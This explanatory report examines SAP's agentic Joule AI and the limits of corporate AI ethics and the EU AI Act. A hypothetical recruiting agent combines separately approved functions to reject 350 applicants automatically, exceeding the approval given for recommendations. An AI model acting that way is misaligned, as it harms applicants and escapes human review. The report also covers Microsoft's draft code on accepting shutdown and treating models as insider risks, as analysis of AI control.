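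Manoj Swaminathan, who leads the product group behind these agents, described the change as "AI on apps as opposed to AI in apps" in an interview for Dotson's *SAP expands Joule into an agentic work layer* (2026). For instance, Joule would use several programs instead of one to answer a question about a company's total spending. SAP is also adding a planning feature that works out which steps a task needs.

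This makes it less reliable to review AI one use case at a time. Suppose SAP's reviewers have separately approved three recruiting functions that rank applicants, change the status of an application and send e-mails. A recruiter then asks an agent to clear 400 applications. The agent ranks them, marks everyone below fiftieth place as rejected and drafts 350 e-mails. The reviewers approved the ranking as a recommendation, but the three functions together amount to an automated decision.

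The usual safeguards do not reliably prevent this. The recruiter has permission to take each of those steps. The log records the rejections accurately, but this helps only if someone reads it. If one click approves all 350 e-mails, a person has formally approved the result without considering any of the applicants.

Reviewers also cannot check every combination of agents in advance. Three hundred agents form 44,850 possible pairs, not counting longer chains or the agents that customers build themselves. Most of those pairs will never interact, but reviewing each agent alone cannot identify the few that matter.

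SAP announced several controls along with the agents. Other companies' agents must pass through a gateway to call Joule agents. A second gateway, which SAP said was still to come, will check identities, enforce policies and keep an audit trail for AI traffic across a company. A hub lists the agents a company uses, whether or not SAP made them, and a new assistant helps customers meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. These tools can stop an unauthorised agent and help investigators reconstruct what happened. They are less suited to judging whether an authorised series of steps treats people fairly.

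Fixed workflows come closer to solving the recruiting problem. SAP's agents can trigger workflows in n8n, an automation program that follows set rules. In *SAP advances its autonomous enterprise push with smarter, governed Joule agents* (2026), Dotson reported that Ted Way, a product chief at SAP, recommended n8n for work that must follow the same steps in the same order every time. A company could use such a workflow to wait for a recruiter's decision before each rejection. It would have to set that up itself, though, and would lose some of the time the agent was meant to save.

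### Who is responsible for what

At least three organisations usually shape what a business agent does, and each sees only part of it.

| | What it controls | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| **Model provider**, such as OpenAI | Training, tests for dangerous capabilities, which requests the model refuses | What the agent does inside a customer's records |
| **Software vendor**, such as SAP | Choice of model, links to data and other software, default safeguards | The training of outside models, much of each customer's use |
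| **Customer**, such as an employer | Which features are on, who has which permissions, who approves results | Training data, the provider's and vendor's internal tests |

SAP acknowledges in its policy that its level of control depends on whether it or a third party trained or developed a component. If SAP-RPT gives biased predictions, SAP can retrain it. With an outside language model, SAP can change the instructions, filter the output or switch to another model, but it must rely on the provider to correct the training.

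SAP's rule that customers alone are responsible for lawful and intended use is reasonable for an invoice matcher, whose purpose is easy to state. It is harder to apply to an agent that plans its own steps. A recruiter who asks such an agent to clear a backlog of applications may not foresee that it will reject candidates automatically, and SAP designed the planner that selects that step. The gap in accountability is wider for agents that customers build in Joule Studio, which SAP's policy does not list among the AI it covers.

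A contract between SAP and an employer also cannot take away the rights of a job applicant, who never signed it. Like SAP's clause, Workday's defence places responsibility for the decision with the customer, but Lin let the case continue. If the plaintiffs win, vendors may have to pay for decisions that their contracts assign to customers.

### Which vendors accept frontier duties

Two voluntary agreements set duties specifically for advanced general-purpose models. The first is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies that signed promised to define the level at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Microsoft and IBM were among the sixteen initial signatories. The second is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps model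 developers show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. Microsoft and IBM were also on the European Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. SAP, Salesforce and Oracle were not among the first signatories of either agreement.

Both agreements mainly address companies that train general-purpose models, so not signing them isn't in itself a sign of evasion. Signing also probably demands less of IBM than of Microsoft, because IBM's own Granite models are much smaller than the leading frontier models. But a provider tests its model largely without knowing which business systems a vendor will connect it to, and neither agreement requires SAP to repeat those tests once the model can change a customer's accounts.

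Microsoft has gone furthest of the five, partly because it both trains models and sells business software. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must leave a task unfinished if finishing it would require getting around a rule. An agent following the draft should leave the recruiter's backlog uncleared if it could not get the approvals it needed. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is due to guide development only from 2027. The code also applies only to Microsoft's own models, while Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's.

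A month later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared advanced models to powerful insiders who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. The comparison suits business agents because an insider can do damage with valid permissions. Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task. In the recruiting example, that would help only if someone noticed in time, since the recruiter could not recall rejections already sent.

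## Is corporate AI ethics a substitute for regulation?

Nearly all the rules described so far are self-regulation, in which a company writes the rules, applies them to itself and decides what happens when someone breaks them. Critics suspect that many such rules are "ethics washing", the use of ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) made this charge against the technology industry as a whole.

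The legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted much of the criticism but thought some critics went too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she distinguished ethics as a façade that a company uses to deflect criticism from ethics as a form of inquiry, in which people ask what a technology is for, whom it might harm and whether anyone should build it. "Ethics bashing" is her term for dismissing the inquiry because companies misuse the word "ethics". Green and Pham (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, describe her position as a middle ground. On this view, the name of SAP's Steering Committee and SAP's motives for creating it don't determine whether the committee does real inquiry. It does some if its discussions can change or stop a product, even if SAP also advertises it.

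### Ethics as a way to avoid law

The policy scholar Ben Wagner argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that ethics had become the easy option for governments and companies. Politicians who endorse principles can appear to act without confronting an industry, and a company can pick the principles it finds least demanding. Neither gives the people affected an enforceable right. Wagner did not want companies to drop ethics, but he set conditions for taking it seriously, including independent outside oversight and transparent decisions. SAP would struggle to meet those two conditions because the outsiders who advise it and audit its management system do not oversee its decisions on individual use cases, and it does not publish those decisions.

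Green describes how industry weakened the principles themselves. The European Commission's expert group on AI had 52 members, only four of them ethicists. One of the four, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was responsible for proposing red lines for AI, but industry representatives removed them from the group's guidelines. SAP had an employee in the group, though Green does not say which companies objected.

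In *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth*, Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta (2025) defend self-regulation as a stopgap. They argue that companies can write workable rules faster than legislators can and that lawmakers can build on the results, but they concede that voluntary rules alone will not hold every company to account. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering before governments had regulated it. Green draws the opposite lesson from Asilomar. He says the organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda and presented the rest as technical questions so that biologists could go on governing themselves. Both accounts can be true, because laboratories adopted real precautions partly to keep regulators out.

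SAP's record is similarly mixed. It published its first AI principles in 2018, more than two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, but some law already applied. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, identified non-discrimination and data protection law as the main legal tools against biased AI, including AI that selects job applicants. It also found that most discrimination laws protect listed characteristics such as skin colour, so they may not cover a system that sorts people into new groups.

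SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, has since argued for lighter rules. In October 2024 he told CNBC that Europe should regulate the outcomes of AI and not the technology itself. In a July 2025 interview with the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, he and Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, called on the EU to revise its AI rules, which they said were holding back innovation. Busch also described the EU's Data Act, a law on access to data, as "toxic" for digital business.

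Those statements support part of Wagner's charge, because SAP was promoting its own ethics policy while its chief executive asked for less regulation. The timing of SAP's latest policy is evidence against it. SAP extended its own rules to suppliers' AI in June 2026, the same month the European Parliament adopted amendments that postponed the Act's main duties. A company that used ethics only to avoid regulation would have had little reason to tighten its rules as the legal pressure eased, although SAP had probably drafted the changes before the vote.

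Saving money on compliance is not a convincing motive either. The Commission puts the extra cost of certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). Even if all of the roughly 378 use cases SAP classed as high-risk in 2025 also counted as high-risk in law, which is unlikely, the total would be about €15 million at most, less than a thousandth of SAP's cloud revenue that year. Product delays and customers' reluctance to buy could cost SAP far more. But SAP also sells an assistant that helps customers comply with the Act, so it can earn money from the regulation it wants to loosen.

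### Principles without sanctions

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, compared AI with medicine in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Doctors share the aim of protecting their patients' health and have legal duties to them. Their profession has spent centuries working out what its principles require, and a doctor who violates them can lose the right to practise. AI developers have no common aim of this kind, owe their duties mainly to their employers and need no licence. A developer can therefore interpret a principle such as fairness to suit the project. Green adds that computing's professional societies can do little to members who break their codes of ethics.

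An employer can supply some of what the AI profession lacks. SAP's policy binds its staff, and the policy's red lines are much more specific than general principles. Salesforce's contracts bind its customers too.

But a company can also change its own rules. SAP did not need an outside body's permission to drop its red line against environmental damage, whereas a hospital cannot decide on its own to release its doctors from their duties to patients.

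### Ethics staff and product deadlines

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied the people who handle ethics inside technology companies. They found three beliefs that hinder the work: that technology can solve social problems, that talented engineers are the best judges of what to do, and that the market should decide what companies build. Ethics staff who want to be heard learn to present their proposals as good for business. Green objects that proposals which would cost the company money then tend to disappear.

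For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events. The staff described colleagues who agreed with them but had a launch date to meet. Product teams had numerical targets for revenue or users, but nobody could say exactly how fair a model had to be. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff had no authority to require changes, so they had to persuade people one at a time. Some felt that objecting too loudly put their careers at risk.

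The sample was small and may have been skewed, since many of the more than 150 people the researchers contacted declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Ali and colleagues nevertheless reject the view that corporate AI ethics is simply ethics washing. Staff sometimes won changes to products, but their success depended on who happened to be on the other team.

A much larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding about priorities. It covers 161 studies of people working in industry, published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them mention that companies often put responsible AI behind other AI development. The review also found progress since about 2023, with more companies having specialist roles, routine fairness tests and steering committees. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research,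 which makes the unflattering main finding more credible. Few of the studies looked specifically at generative AI, so the review provides less evidence about products like Joule.

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to argue that competition can cause ethics bodies to lose influence over what a company launches, even while they remain visible. His evidence is limited because he conducted no interviews and chose companies partly for their known disputes over AI ethics or governance. Because of that selection, his cases cannot show how common the problem is. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, which could mean that Microsoft's reviewers have more influence or that fewer of its disputes reach the press.

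Ali's interviewees said that product teams often consulted them shortly before launch, when changes were expensive. SAP avoids this problem by requiring an assessment at the start of development. Being based in Germany may also help SAP, since one study in Deng's review found that the country's tradition of works councils, which represent employees within a company, had helped ethical frameworks become established there. But SAP is adding hundreds of agents, and its reviewers presumably feel the same pressure to keep up.

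### Outside advisers without a veto

A company that appoints its own ethics board can choose sympathetic members, ignore their advice or close the board. In March 2019, Google announced an outside ethics council of eight people. More than 2,000 employees then signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met.

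The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had more influence. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 it voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The members had no formal power to prevent the announcement, though they could embarrass the company once by resigning.

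Outsiders arguably should not have a veto, because they know less about the products than employees do and do not have to answer to customers for a delay. An outside panel also could not decide every SAP case, given 860 assessments in a year. These objections are much weaker for a handful of the most serious cases, on which a panel could rule and publish its reasons. Deng and colleagues found that review boards with outside oversight were rare and often lacked clear authority.

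SAP's Advisory Panel may have less leverage than Axon's board had, because the public might not notice if one of its unnamed members resigned.

### What the scores and rankings measure

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce but not SAP or Oracle, made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. Microsoft scored 73.3 percent, IBM 53.3 percent and Salesforce 50 percent.

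These scores measure disclosure, so a company that did the work but published nothing about it received a zero. Most companies got full marks for watermarking, many because they made no audio or image models to watermark. For one indicator, which bears directly on the position of ethics staff, the researchers looked for evidence that a company gave its trust and safety team adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, passed.

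SAP cites other assessments. In their handbook, Lombana Diaz and colleagues cite research by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, which found that 12.4 percent of 2,972 companies, or roughly 370, including SAP, have a policy to ensure human oversight of AI. The figure does not measure whether recruiters ever overrule the software. Medert uses it to illustrate how rare SAP's approach is, though he concedes in the same article that a policy alone does not establish effective oversight. SAP also had an advantage in this assessment because it had built its policy on UNESCO's own Recommendation.

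The handbook also mentions praise from the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, a group of investors and civil society organisations. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that rates large companies, coordinates the coalition. The Alliance's ethical AI indicator relies on what companies disclose, such as their principles and how they apply them. SAP deserves credit for disclosing more than most, because outsiders need that information to criticise its processes. But a tool that ranks job applicants could treat older people unfairly without affecting SAP's standing in either assessment.

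### What the law adds, and when

The AI Act will make some of these promises enforceable, but later than planned. The EU amended it in 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amendment delayed the main high-risk duties by 16 months without changing their core. *EU AI Act implementation* (2026), from the EU research project ALFIE, notes that the amendment also widened the restrictions on harmful uses, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028.

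| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI; EU powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in eight areas, including employment |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products |

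SAP's red lines overlap with the bans already in force, and its 2026 handbook has a chapter on complying with the Act. But SAP can rewrite its red lines, while it has to obey a legal ban until legislators change it. Legislators do respond to pressure, but Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. On that reading, Klein got a delay but little of the revision he had asked for.

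From December 2027, SAP, as the provider, will have to manage the applicant-ranking feature's risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer will have to tell applicants that it is using the feature to help decide about them. A rejected applicant will be able to ask the employer to explain the feature's role in the decision. The applicant will also be able to complain to a national authority, which can demand SAP's records and order SAP to correct or withdraw the product. Under SAP's own rules, an applicant who wants reasons or has a complaint depends on SAP to act against its own product.

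The penalties are also much larger. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Seven percent of SAP's 2025 cloud revenue alone is nearly €1.5 billion. The ceiling for breaches of the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

Customers also carry legal risk, and they cannot pass it all to the vendor by contract. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that a customer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies an AI system or repurposes it for a high-risk use. An employer that used Joule Studio to build its own agent for ranking job applicants could take on those duties.

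The law will still rely heavily on companies' own reviews. Providers of hiring systems assess whether their own products meet the requirements, so much of the work may fall to the same people who run SAP's ethics process. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company satisfies a regulator with committees and paperwork without changing its products. They cite research on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law with formal procedures that courts then accepted as evidence of good conduct.

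Yet the same review suggests that regulation can strengthen the position of ethics staff. Practitioners often cite existing or expected laws to persuade managers to pay for responsible AI work, and companies have hired people and written policies before a law took effect. The 16-month delay therefore probably reduces ethics staff's bargaining power. In the meantime, rejected applicants in the EU can rely on data protection and discrimination law, but not yet on the AI Act's high-risk duties.
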